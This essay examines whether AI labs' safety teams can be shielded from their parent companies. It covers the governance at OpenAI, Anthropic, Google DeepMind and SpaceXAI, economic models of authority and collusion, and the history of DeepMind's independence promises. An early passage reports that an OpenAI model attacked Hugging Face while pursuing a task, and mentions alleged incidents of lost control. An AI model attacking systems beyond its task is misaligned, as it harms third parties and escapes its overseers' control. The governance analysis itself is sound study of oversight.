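# Can Internal Firewalls Keep an AI Lab's Safety Team Independent of Its Parent Company?

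## What it means to firewall a safety team from its parent company

A firewall, as regulators and company lawyers use the word, is a set of conduct rules that keeps one part of a business from influencing another part that should make its own judgements. Banks, audit firms and telephone companies have had such rules for decades. The idea now comes up for the companies that build the most capable AI models, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division all judge the dangers of their own products, mostly with their own staff.

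Suppose a safety team finds, three weeks before a launch, that a new model can break into well-defended computer networks. The launch is worth a lot of money, and rivals are close behind. The executives who want the launch also set the team's pay, choose its head and can dissolve it. The team may press its case and lose, or its members may soften the finding before anyone asks them to, which nobody outside would notice.

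OpenAI faced part of this situation in 2026. In July, one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that on 7 August the company paused internal work on an unreleased model, Astra, until it could meet stricter security controls. Three weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first it had placed at that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. But in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he counted as 80 incidents of lost control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that he alleged a culture that "prioritizes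 growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Outsiders have trouble weighing OpenAI's account against Bonta's, since most of the people who saw the evidence work for OpenAI.

### The parties and the rules between them

The safety function is the people and procedures that assess a model's dangers and can recommend or order a delay, a restriction or a stop. It is wider than any one team, which matters when a company reorganises. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, independence depends on who assesses the risks now and who they answer to.

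A safety team's parent company is the company that owns, funds or directs the unit the team sits in. The term covers two arrangements. A corporation may own a whole lab, as Google owns DeepMind, which spent years seeking autonomy from it. Or a company may have its own safety team that must judge its products, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and then the firewall has to separate colleagues who share a chief executive. Google DeepMind combines the two, because its safety staff answer to the lab's leaders, who answer to Google.

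One of the three main devices firewalls use is an information barrier, which controls who may see or pass on which information. It might keep a draft test result from the sales staff until the evaluators have finished, so that nobody can lobby the evaluators over it, or keep revenue forecasts from the evaluators.

Limits on staff movement address divided loyalties. A secondment is a temporary posting to another unit or organisation with a right to return, so an evaluator on secondment from a product team has a reason not to annoy colleagues they may rejoin. A cooling-off period bars someone from moving between the overseeing and the overseen body for a set time.

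Independent appointments mean that someone other than the executives being overseen chooses and removes the overseers. Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, took his model from independent US agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed is funded by interest on its own securities instead of an annual grant from Congress. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposed protecting OpenAI's safety bodies in similar ways, through limits on removal, board ratification of appointments, and funding that does not depend on the company's growth. He conceded that these protections would add friction and cost, and that government regulation would still be necessary.

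All these measures guard against capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Capture can result from years of sharing offices, stock options and hopes for a product, even without bribes or threats.

### A ladder from promises to ownership

A company can separate its safety function to varying degrees. The usual terms for the options come from competition and telecoms regulation, and are ordered by how much the parent gives up.

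| Rung | What changes for the safety team | What the parent can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural measure | The company accepts a rule about how it must act, such as a ban on product managers contacting evaluators about an unfinished test. Ownership stays as it is. | Rewrite the rule, reassign the staff, cut the budget |
| Functional separation | The team runs apart from the rest of the company under special rules, with its own managers and perhaps its own offices and systems, but without its own legal identity. | Dissolve the unit or merge it back |
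| Legal separation | The team becomes a company with its own board. The parent still owns it. | Replace the directors, withhold money, close the subsidiary |
| Structural separation | Ownership and control move outside the parent altogether. | Refuse access to its models or stop paying for assessments, unless a law or contract prevents it |

Only the first three rungs are firewalls in the strict sense, because a firewall restrains a parent from steering a unit it still owns. Each step up removes one of the parent's means of control, but it also tends to reduce the evaluators' access to what they evaluate, since an outside organisation has no automatic right to see an unreleased model, its training data or engineers' messages about its faults.

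Some arrangements span more than one level of separation. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access to its staff, models or records, but is employed by an outside organisation. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements that give four outside organisations this kind of access. OpenAI's internal oversight also spans levels. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety decisions and can delay releases, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a legally separate nonprofit. However, the evaluators whose findings the committee needs work for the company.

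### Who can overrule whom today

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an "appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before a model is released, but doesn't name that function. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) identifies the lab's own Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases, while a council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent, advises on long-term risks. A commentary on the framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called its governance section thin and noted how much it relies on internal judgement.

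Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on a release. The same leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group gives advice, but leadership can decide without it. The SSC can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was looking to revise the framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, keeps the same bodies but is rather loosely worded, with the company's determinations subject to a process in which they "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

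Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who carries out the company's risk policy, decide whether to go ahead. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake and elect part of the board. The board and the trust must also approve the underlying risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

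SpaceX has absorbed xAI, which makes the Grok models, as The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* reported. It now runs xAI as a unit called SpaceXAI. The unit's current risk policy (xAI, 2026), in effect since 30 June, covers the development, deployment and release of those models. Because SpaceX owns the unit, SpaceX's managers rank above whoever inside it approves a release.

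### Finding out, reporting and stopping

People who call a safety team independent may have any of three things in mind, and a team can have one without the others.

To investigate a model freely, a safety team needs access to it, enough time and computing power to test it, and the right to choose the tests. A company can prevent an awkward test without forbidding it, for example by handing over the model only four days before launch. OpenAI's advisory group has some of this freedom on paper, since it can ask for deeper research when the standard tests leave it unsure.

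Freedom to report means that staff can send a finding, unedited, to someone able to act on it, without being punished for doing so. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously and choose among recipients, at least one of whom is an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's reporting line. Complaints about that officer can go to a board member. The company also commits to showing unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, which makes the findings hard to suppress, and to not using non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

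The power to stop is the rarest of the three. OpenAI's framework explicitly denies it to the advisory group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closer, because the job includes approving development and deployment decisions. But the officer is an employee, and the policy's rules on procedure and governance do not settle what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

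These freedoms depend on one another. Caputo noted in 2024 that OpenAI's board could veto a release but relied for its information on groups whose members the chief executive controlled. A veto does little good if directors never hear of a reason to use it. Giving evaluators more power to stop a launch may also reduce their freedom to find out about problems, because the product team then has a reason to show them less. Similarly, information barriers that shield evaluators from commercial pressure may also keep them from learning what the company plans to ship.

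### Whether outsiders have reason to believe it

An arrangement could provide all of this today and still deserve little trust if the parent can undo it once it starts to harm the parent's interests. Economists and political scientists call a promise a credible commitment if its maker will still have reason to keep it, or will be unable to break it, when keeping it becomes burdensome. Credibility is therefore separate from independence. It concerns what the public can reasonably expect of an arrangement under pressure, and good conduct in easy times is little evidence of that.

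Anthropic's policy has already gone through one such change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 the company replaced that promise with plans for itself and a longer list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argued that if one careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. That argument deserves consideration, but anyone who relied on the 2023 promise was relying on something Anthropic could withdraw. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

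Formal powers can also fail when they are used. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but within days he was reinstated and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

AI companies have also accepted financially costly delays. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced at the end of November 2026 that the company would put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. OpenAI says that it has held back models too. These decisions count in the companies' favour, but chief executives made them. Anthropic's delay shows how Amodei weighed the risk, but it is weak evidence of what the safety staff could have achieved if he had weighed it differently. A case in which the safety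 staff wanted to stop and the executives did not would settle the matter, but outsiders usually cannot observe such disagreements.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's SSC in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He did not ask the public to take his presence on the SSC as reassurance.

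People disagree sharply about whether and how to separate a safety team from its parent company. Some think a well-designed internal firewall is enough if it takes control of appointments, removals and money away from the chief executive. Others think only outside ownership will work, because an owner can rewrite any rule it has made for its own staff. A third group rejects separation and argues that safety work does more good when merged with development, where researchers can catch a problem while the model is still taking shape. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reported that OpenAI has moved in this direction in its reorganisation.

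## Why a parent company can take back the independence it grants

A parent company that promises to leave a safety team alone still owns the team. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued that formal authority exists only at the top of a firm, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Everyone lower down has only those decision rights that the boss chooses to grant and can take back.

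A boss can benefit from lending authority to a subordinate. In one model, the subordinate searches for projects and the boss approves or vetoes them. Some projects benefit the subordinate but cost the boss money. If the boss vetoes all of those, the subordinate stops searching hard, and the boss loses good projects too. She may do better by promising to approve whatever he proposes and accepting an occasional bad project. No court will enforce that promise, so it lasts only while the boss would lose more from the subordinate's future distrust than she would gain by vetoing the current project.

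A chief executive who promises to respect a safety team's objections usually has reason to keep that promise, because most objections do little harm to the business and honouring them keeps the evaluators motivated. The executive may break the promise when honouring an objection would hurt the company more than keeping the promise would benefit it in future. This is most likely with the most valuable launches.

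Baker, Gibbons and Murphy considered selling the unit as one way to make the transfer permanent, since the decision right then belongs to another owner. They also showed that a boss's temptation to break a promise depends on what she knows. If she cannot tell which projects are bad for her, she cannot single them out for a veto. This partly supports using information barriers, but nobody can hide a blocked launch from the executives who planned it.

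### Who decides in practice

A boss who has the right to decide has less control over the decision when she doesn't know the facts. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, the boss learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss knows the facts, she picks the option she likes best; otherwise she approves the subordinate's proposal, because she might choose something worse on her own. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E)e. If the boss learns the facts 30% of the time and the subordinate 80%, he controls 56% of the decisions, even though she could overrule him on any of them.

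Safety evaluators might have considerable power even where company policy gives them none, because they ran the tests and the executives didn't. But that power depends on what executives do when they hear nothing useful. Aghion and Tirole assumed that some projects are so bad that an uninformed boss would rather do nothing than choose blindly. An AI company close to a launch may instead ship the model unless someone shows that it is too dangerous. An evaluator with worrying but inconclusive results then has little influence over the decision. A rule that no model ships without a signed assessment would restore some of that influence.

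Urgency also matters. Aghion and Tirole found that the less time a boss has, the less carefully she checks a proposal and the more likely she is to approve it. A hurried launch therefore favours whoever wrote the launch proposal, normally the product team.

OpenAI's board could veto releases in 2024, but it had less real authority than formal authority. Caputo pointed out that if the testing team saw a risk and the Safety Advisory Group didn't consider it a real problem, the group could recommend doing nothing. The group's one-year terms also left little time to build institutional memory.

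An owner might grant independence it can take back partly because people investigate less when they expect to be overruled. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if the boss learns the facts 60% of the time and her preferred choice would give the subordinate half of what he wants, then finding out the facts himself is worth 40% of his best outcome when she can overrule him and 70% when she can't.

A boss's right to overrule a subordinate also affects what he tells her. If he has early information, he can share it, which makes it easier for her to investigate, or keep quiet. He gains by telling her only if the share of his best outcome that he expects from her choice is greater than his own chance of learning the facts. An evaluator who usually learns the facts, and who expects executives to make bad choices about safety, therefore does better by staying silent. An independent agent in the same economic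 model doesn't have this reason for silence, because the boss can't use the information to overrule him. Where interests diverge widely, this result counts against the common worry that separation deprives a company of information about its own models. Where interests are close and explaining things takes effort, Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate may communicate more than an independent agent would.

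Their theory also predicts that an owner will give away decisions that matter little to the owner and a lot to the subordinate, or decisions on which the owner trusts the subordinate's judgement. The release of a flagship model matters a great deal to the owner, so one would expect AI companies to let safety teams choose their tests but keep the release decision at the top. The published policies mostly do that. Leaders may also keep decisions because they enjoy making them. Dessein and Holden (2021) modelled hierarchies in which people have this preference and found that the hoarding of decision rights is especially severe at the top.

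Outsiders can't measure real authority just by counting how often executives overrule the safety team. Aghion and Tirole warned that such a count needs correcting for self-censorship, because people stop proposing what they know will be rejected. If a company has no recorded overrulings, its executives may be deferring to the safety team, or its evaluators may have stopped making proposals they expect to lose.

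### When a promise of independence holds

A small model makes the owner's choice easier to see. It is a deliberate simplification of the reasoning in Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, with invented numbers. A safety team objects to a launch, and the parent either honours the objection or overrules it. Five quantities matter:

- T is what the parent gains by overruling.
- K is the legal and financial cost of doing so.
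- q is the chance that people whose trust matters find out.
- R is what being trusted is worth to the parent each month.
- δ is the monthly discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives next month.

The parent honours the objection if

**T ≤ K + q·δR/(1 − δ)**

The fraction δR/(1 − δ) adds up today's value of trust in every future month. Next month's R is worth δR today, the following month's is worth δ²R, and so on. If people discover the breach, the parent loses the whole sum.

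Interest rates alone would put the monthly discount factor, δ, above 0.99. A lower δ mostly reflects the chance that the parent will soon stop benefiting from being trusted. If each month has a 5% chance of being the last in which the parent's reputation matters, δ is about 0.95 and the average horizon is 20 months. A δ of 0.9 shortens the average horizon to 10 months, which might describe a company that expects someone to win the AI race soon.

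Suppose that overruling the team is worth $100 million and that trust is worth $10 million a month.

| Situation | q | K | δ | Right-hand side | Does the promise hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone would find out | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | $190m | Yes |
| An even chance of discovery | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | $95m | No |
| The same, with a cost of overruling | 0.5 | $20m | 0.95 | $115m | Yes |
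| Certain discovery, but a short horizon | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | $90m | No |

The parent is equally well-meaning in all four rows. With no cost of overruling and δ at 0.95, the promise holds only if the chance of discovery is about 53% or more. A fairly modest cost of overruling, K, can make the promise hold at a lower chance, though the table assumes the parent always bears this cost. If the $20 million were instead a fine imposed only on discovery, its expected cost would be $10 million, and the total of $105 million would only just be enough.

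Aghion and Tirole described something close to K, which they called contingent delegation. The subordinate can act without approval, and the boss can reverse the decision afterwards at a high cost. The boss then steps in only when she would lose more by letting the decision stand. They compared this to impeachment, which lets a legislature take back a president's authority, but only through a difficult procedure. A high K therefore protects an evaluator's ordinary decisions better than the exceptional ones. In the first row of the table, the parent company would break its promise for a launch worth $200 million but not for one worth $100 million.

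The inequality has no term for danger to the public. That danger counts only to the extent that it harms the parent, through lawsuits, lost trust or damage to its own business, any of which would reduce T or add to the right-hand side. A parent could honour an objection to a fairly harmless model and overrule one to a very dangerous model, if launching the dangerous one were worth more to it.

The devices in a firewall affect different terms. Outside assessors who may publish and staff who can go straight to a director raise q. So do limits on secondments and rehiring, which make evaluators less afraid to report being overruled. Protected budgets and directors whom the parent can remove only for cause raise K, as do charter and trust provisions, which the parent would have to amend or break. Keeping launch bonuses away from the executives who rule on safety lowers T for those executives.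 Public commitments raise R if customers and staff would leave over a breach. An information barrier that keeps executives out of unfinished tests raises K, since interfering then means breaking a written rule, but one that keeps findings from the rest of the staff lowers q. Structural separation removes the parent's right to overrule. None of these has much effect on δ, which depends on how long the company thinks its reputation will matter.

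### When silence suits the safety team

The inequality applies only once someone has objected, and supervisors and the people they supervise can agree that nobody will object. Jean Tirole modeled such agreements in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a principal wants information, an agent has something to hide, and a supervisor sometimes finds proof of it. The supervisor can conceal the proof but cannot forge it. Because the agent gains from concealment, he will offer the supervisor something in return. In an office, that could be money, but it could also be friendship, help with a promotion, or a place on the product team later.

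Tirole's answer was to pay the supervisor at least as much for disclosing evidence as the supervisor would gain by hiding it. *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) sets out the calculation. Favours lose value when they have to be secret, so the supervisor receives only part of what the agent gives up. If the agent would lose $10 million through disclosure and 60% of any side payment reaches the supervisor, the principal has to offer $6 million for the evidence. Anything that makes favours harder to deliver, such as a ban on moving back to the product team, reduces the amount the principal has to offer.

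That solution works only if the principal keeps her word. Suzuki also considered a principal who rewrites the agent's contract as soon as the supervisor reports. The agent foresees this and offers to pay the supervisor to stay silent, so the principal has to outbid him. Production then falls further below the efficient level than it would with no supervisor, and the loss grows as the supervisor gets better at finding proof. An AI company could face a similar problem if it immediately sets harsher targets for a product team every time the team admits a weakness.

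Supervisors can also take payment for not monitoring. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it when monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. A safety test that runs automatically on every version of an AI model is harder to skip than one that takes specialists a month.

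In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) modeled shareholders who can choose between internal and external auditors. Internal auditors cost nothing extra but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are costly but never collude. Kofman and Lawarree showed that the best contract may use the external auditors at random. An AI company could similarly keep its well-informed internal team and have outsiders recheck some of its conclusions, without telling the team in advance which ones. An evaluator tempted to soften a finding would then risk exposure, and the company would not have to pay for two full assessments of every model.

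Kofman and Lawarree also found that the harshest possible punishment is not the best policy. A manager who faces a heavier penalty will offer a bigger bribe, which makes collusion more costly to prevent. Similarly, a product lead who would lose their job over one bad test result has a strong reason to suppress it. But auditors are useless in the model if the manager has little to lose or if the auditors have poor information. Even an honest outside assessor could have too little information after only a few days' access to an AI system.

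The argument here depends heavily on the assumption that external auditors never collude. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, dropped that assumption and had two corruptible supervisors check each other. Suppose concealment is worth $10 million to the agent, so he can afford at most $5 million for each supervisor. If the principal pays a supervisor more than $5 million for exposing the other's lie, and punishes the liar by more than the bribe was worth, each supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does.

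The scheme fails if the supervisors can talk to each other, and repeated dealings make collusion more likely. Sending two supervisors every time is also costly, so Kofman and Lawarree looked at sending the second only sometimes. They found that this stops collusion only if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor that another came first, without letting the agent know. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has already lied is certain to collect the reward, so bribing them would cost the agent more than their silence is worth. An AI company that hires the same few assessors for each model is closer to the repeated case. Mookherjee et al. (2020) pointed out that assessors often already know the people they assess, and included company directors and chief executives among their examples. Economists had paid little attention to how this affects contract design.

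Most of these models assume that the principal wants to know the truth. That assumption fits AI companies badly, because a parent may prefer not to have a damaging finding on record. Vafaï's *La collusion dans les firmes* extends the standard model to collusion between the principal and the supervisor, who may have their own reasons to hide information together. If the chief executive and the head of safety would both rather not have the finding, a reward for disclosure paid by the chief executive won't work. The reward, or the random check, has to come from someone who gains from hearing bad news, such as a regulator, an insurer or a board with its own staff.

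### Can reputation keep the owner honest?

The best reply is that R, the monthly value of outside trust, may be very large. AI companies sell to banks, hospitals and governments, which have reason to care whether a supplier ignores its own safety staff. They also depend on researchers who can find work elsewhere and on regulators who can help or hinder them. Suppose that trust is worth $50 million a month instead of $10 million. With δ at 0.95 and an even chance of discovery, overruling the safety team would lead to an expected loss of $475 million, far more than a gain of $100 million. Employees also tend to learn of a breach well before the public does, so q, the chance of discovery, may be high among the people the company most needs to keep. A US court accepted an argument of this kind in 2022, when it allowed the health insurer UnitedHealth to buy a company that handled rival insurers'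 data.

Aghion and Tirole agreed that reputation can restrain a boss. If she is patient and deals with many subordinates over time, she may gain from being known for rarely interfering. But the reputation they described is for interfering only when the matter is important to her, so her subordinates gain independence only on small questions. A safety team most needs independence on the large ones, since its objection to a model that could do great harm matters much more than its objection to a minor product update.

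They also noted that such restraint isn't credible in a one-off situation, where an informed boss would overrule whenever it suited her. A frontier model launch may be close to a one-off situation. If executives believe that the next model will decide which company leads the industry, T could run to billions of dollars, and they may expect the winner's customers to stay whatever happened to the safety team. That belief also shortens their horizon, which lowers δ. R shrinks for all developers if they all overrule their evaluators, because customers who object have nowhere better to go.

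Hidden breaches weaken the argument just as much. If trust is worth $50 million a month but the chance of discovery is only 10%, the expected loss is $95 million, so the parent goes ahead with the $100 million launch. A parent can often keep the chance that low because it seldom needs to overrule anyone openly. It can shorten the testing period, narrow the question or move a stubborn evaluator to other work, and each of these has an innocent explanation. A valuable reputation also gives the parent more reason to hide what it has done. Customers may be alarmed to read that a safety team objected to a product they use, even if the company then listened, so a parent that cares about their trust may prefer that nobody writes the objection down.

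## How Google's promises of independence to DeepMind fared, 2014 to 2026

DeepMind has spent longer than any other leading AI lab trying to stay independent of an owner. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million. Over the next twelve years, the lab obtained or made several promises about who would control its technology and how it would be used. Enough is now public about these promises to ask who could have enforced each one.

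### The conditions of the 2014 sale

DeepMind was in a strong bargaining position in 2013. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), a magazine investigation that drew on 25 mostly anonymous sources, reported that the company had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games. Amir Efrati's *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014) reported that Facebook also wanted to buy it. Hassabis spent much of the year negotiating a deal that would give DeepMind Google's money and computing power but let it run as a separate entity.

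Two of the conditions dealt with dangerous uses of the technology. Under the first, as Hassabis described it, "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". The second was an ethics board. The Hassabis quotation appears in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) by Alex Turner, who was a research scientist at the lab until June 2026.

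For five years the public knew little about the Ethics Board except that Google had promised it. Hodson then reported that the board was established by a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted and both sides had signed the year before the sale. The agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, under the board's control. One person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and neither company named the board's members.

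As Hodson describes it, the agreement was strong but narrow. It covered AGI, and in 2014 DeepMind had nothing that anyone would have called AGI, so Google gave up little at the time. The agreement's effect would also depend heavily on who decided that AGI had arrived, which Hodson's account doesn't make clear. If Google could dispute that decision, it could keep treating each new system as an ordinary product.

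The contract would also have been hard to enforce. It was between DeepMind and Google, and after the sale Google was DeepMind's only shareholder. Under English law a sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors, so Google could have removed any DeepMind directors who tried to sue it, unless the agreement protected their seats. A member of the public would have found it even harder to enforce the contract, because English law lets outsiders do so only if the terms give them that right or are meant to benefit a group that the contract identifies, and the companies never published the terms.

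The military condition had different possible claimants, the sellers of DeepMind, who were parties to the sale. But they had already been paid, and Peter Thiel and the other early investors had made a return of about 5,000%. A court would normally compensate sellers only for their own losses, and a later military contract would have caused them none. They could have asked a judge to forbid such a contract, but at least one of them would have had to care enough to sue.

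Hodson thought that DeepMind's practical protection came from Hassabis, who had power over Google because the lab's researchers were loyal to him and might leave for Facebook or Apple if he did. Favourable publicity also helped, especially after the lab's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. These protections worked fairly well for some years. Google covered the lab's losses, which reached £282 million in 2017, and Hodson judged in 2019 that it had not interfered much with the lab's main research.

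### Outside reviewers at DeepMind Health

Google's first large intervention was in a peripheral part of DeepMind, its health division, which the lab set up under Suleyman in February 2016. The division's main product, Streams, would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Streams needed sensitive records from British public hospitals. Suleyman therefore appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from health care and technology, and wrote that year that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services".

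The panel could investigate the unit's work and report its findings publicly, and it published annual reports in 2017 and 2018. Its members disagreed about whether that was enough. Mike Bracken asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the accountability and governance powers of non-executive directors. According to several people familiar with the exchange, Suleyman scoffed, and Bracken resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight. DeepMind told Hodson it did not recall the incident. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that its governance was more radical than Bracken had expected, because members owed DeepMind no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

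Huppert had a point. A non-executive director usually has to keep the company's secrets, while a reviewer who may publish can embarrass the company at any time. But a director can also vote when the company decides to sell or merge a division, and the reviewers could not. That mattered in November 2018. On the 8th, Google reported that it had created its own health division, and five days later it was announced that DeepMind Health would join it. Hospitals received three days' notice. The panel ended with the move, so the unit lost its outside reviewers just as its relationship with Google changed most.

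The hospitals were outsiders, but their contracts gave them legal power over the company. DeepMind said that no contract had yet moved to Google, that none would without the hospital's consent, and that Google's takeover of Streams did not allow patient data to be used for other Google products. A hospital that distrusted the change could therefore refuse to transfer its contract, and could sue if someone broke it. Britain's information commissioner also had powers under data protection law, and had already found that one partner hospital broke the law in its handling of patient data.

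Of all DeepMind's arrangements, these contracts came closest to giving an outsider standing to enforce a promise, because the hospitals were customers with something to withhold. But the contracts protected the hospitals' own data and service, and gave nobody the right to preserve the review panel or keep the health team out of Google.

### The attempt to write independence into the company's structure

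DeepMind's senior managers had meanwhile been negotiating for a guarantee covering the whole lab. A Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson made the talks public in May 2021, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes it at length. The founders had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. They reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

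Later accounts call the plan a "global interest company". They say it would have had a board of three members from DeepMind, three from Google and three independents, and would have given DeepMind the right to leave with $1 billion. Google and DeepMind have not published the drafts, so these details are less certain than the fact that the talks took place and failed.

Such a board would have let its three independent members settle disputes between Google and DeepMind. If all nine members voted, a decision would have needed five votes, so Google and DeepMind, each voting as a bloc, would each have needed two of the independents to win. Unlike the health reviewers, the independents would have had a formal role in decisions, as members of the governing board. Their independence would have depended on who chose them and who could decline to reappoint them.

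The right to leave addressed a problem that board seats could not solve. Google funded the lab, and even a board that could outvote Google could not make it pay unless a contract required it to. But $1 billion would have covered only roughly 18 months of losses at the 2019 rate, when DeepMind lost £477 million, or about $660 million. The lab would also have lost customers, because it earned money by selling services to other Alphabet companies. A threat to leave would have been most credible if another investor had been ready to fund the lab.

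Google rejected nonprofit status for DeepMind because it made no sense after all the money the company had put in, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). This objection is reasonable from the point of view of Alphabet's shareholders, who had paid for years of research and would have given up control of it just as it began to look valuable. The founders' proposal tied the right to direct a dangerous technology to the right to profit from it. A narrower request, such as an independent veto over the release of certain systems, might have required Google to give up less, though Google would still have been handing over the decisions it cared about most.

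The founders also had less bargaining power in 2021 than in 2013, when they could have refused to sell or sold to someone else. They were now asking an owner to give up rights it already had, and the lab's losses had made it more dependent on that owner every year. Hodson had reported that Alphabet delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale, which weakened their threat to resign.

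Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the negotiations were over and that an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would review DeepMind's research and applications. The Verge identified this board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. The 2014 Ethics Board, by contrast, had included all three of DeepMind's founders. Olson did not report what had happened to the older board, and it is unclear whether the agreement behind it still has any force. DeepMind said it had explored different structures and still had "operational autonomy".

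Hassabis later told his biographer, in remarks that Turner quotes, that he had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning that it would work even if nobody trusted anybody. He came to think that building real trust with Google's leaders was more useful, because they would then include him in discussions when a safety question came up. This is a reasonable position, because a legal veto over one technology may not cover the decision that turns out to matter, while a trusted executive hears about problems early and can influence many choices that nobody foresaw when the contract was written. But the safeguard then depends on one person, who can lose an argument or change jobs.

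### The merger with Google Brain

Hassabis's seat became more important in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group, to compete with OpenAI. He became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Google put him in charge of its "most capable and responsible general AI systems" and said that this research would help power its next products and services.

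The merger broke no known promise, and it gave DeepMind's leaders influence over products they had previously had little say in. It also ended much of the separation that the founders had spent years trying to protect, and it put the people who judged a model's dangers under the same chief as the people who had to ship it. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that a vice president of product, Eli Collins, would join Hassabis's leadership team. Fortune (2023) reported that Alphabet had stopped counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the category for investments with less immediate impact, because other parts of the business were now using its technology.

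The merger made it less clear what the 2014 military promise covered. The promise applied to technology "coming out of DeepMind", but former DeepMind and Brain researchers built the Gemini models together after the merger. A lawyer for Google could have argued that Gemini came out of a different organisation, and no court has considered the question. Any promise tied to one unit has this weakness if the owner can combine that unit with another.

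### The weapons pledges and the Pentagon agreement

By then Google and DeepMind had added public pledges to the private one. In 2018 DeepMind pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed the pledge. The same year, Google's first AI principles ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

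These public statements gave no particular person a right to hold the companies to them. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Hassabis said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues expressed disappointment, but Google kept the new text.

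In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to make their models available for "all lawful use", which would leave no contractual ban on autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk, which hurt its sales to businesses. OpenAI signed an agreement that it said protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

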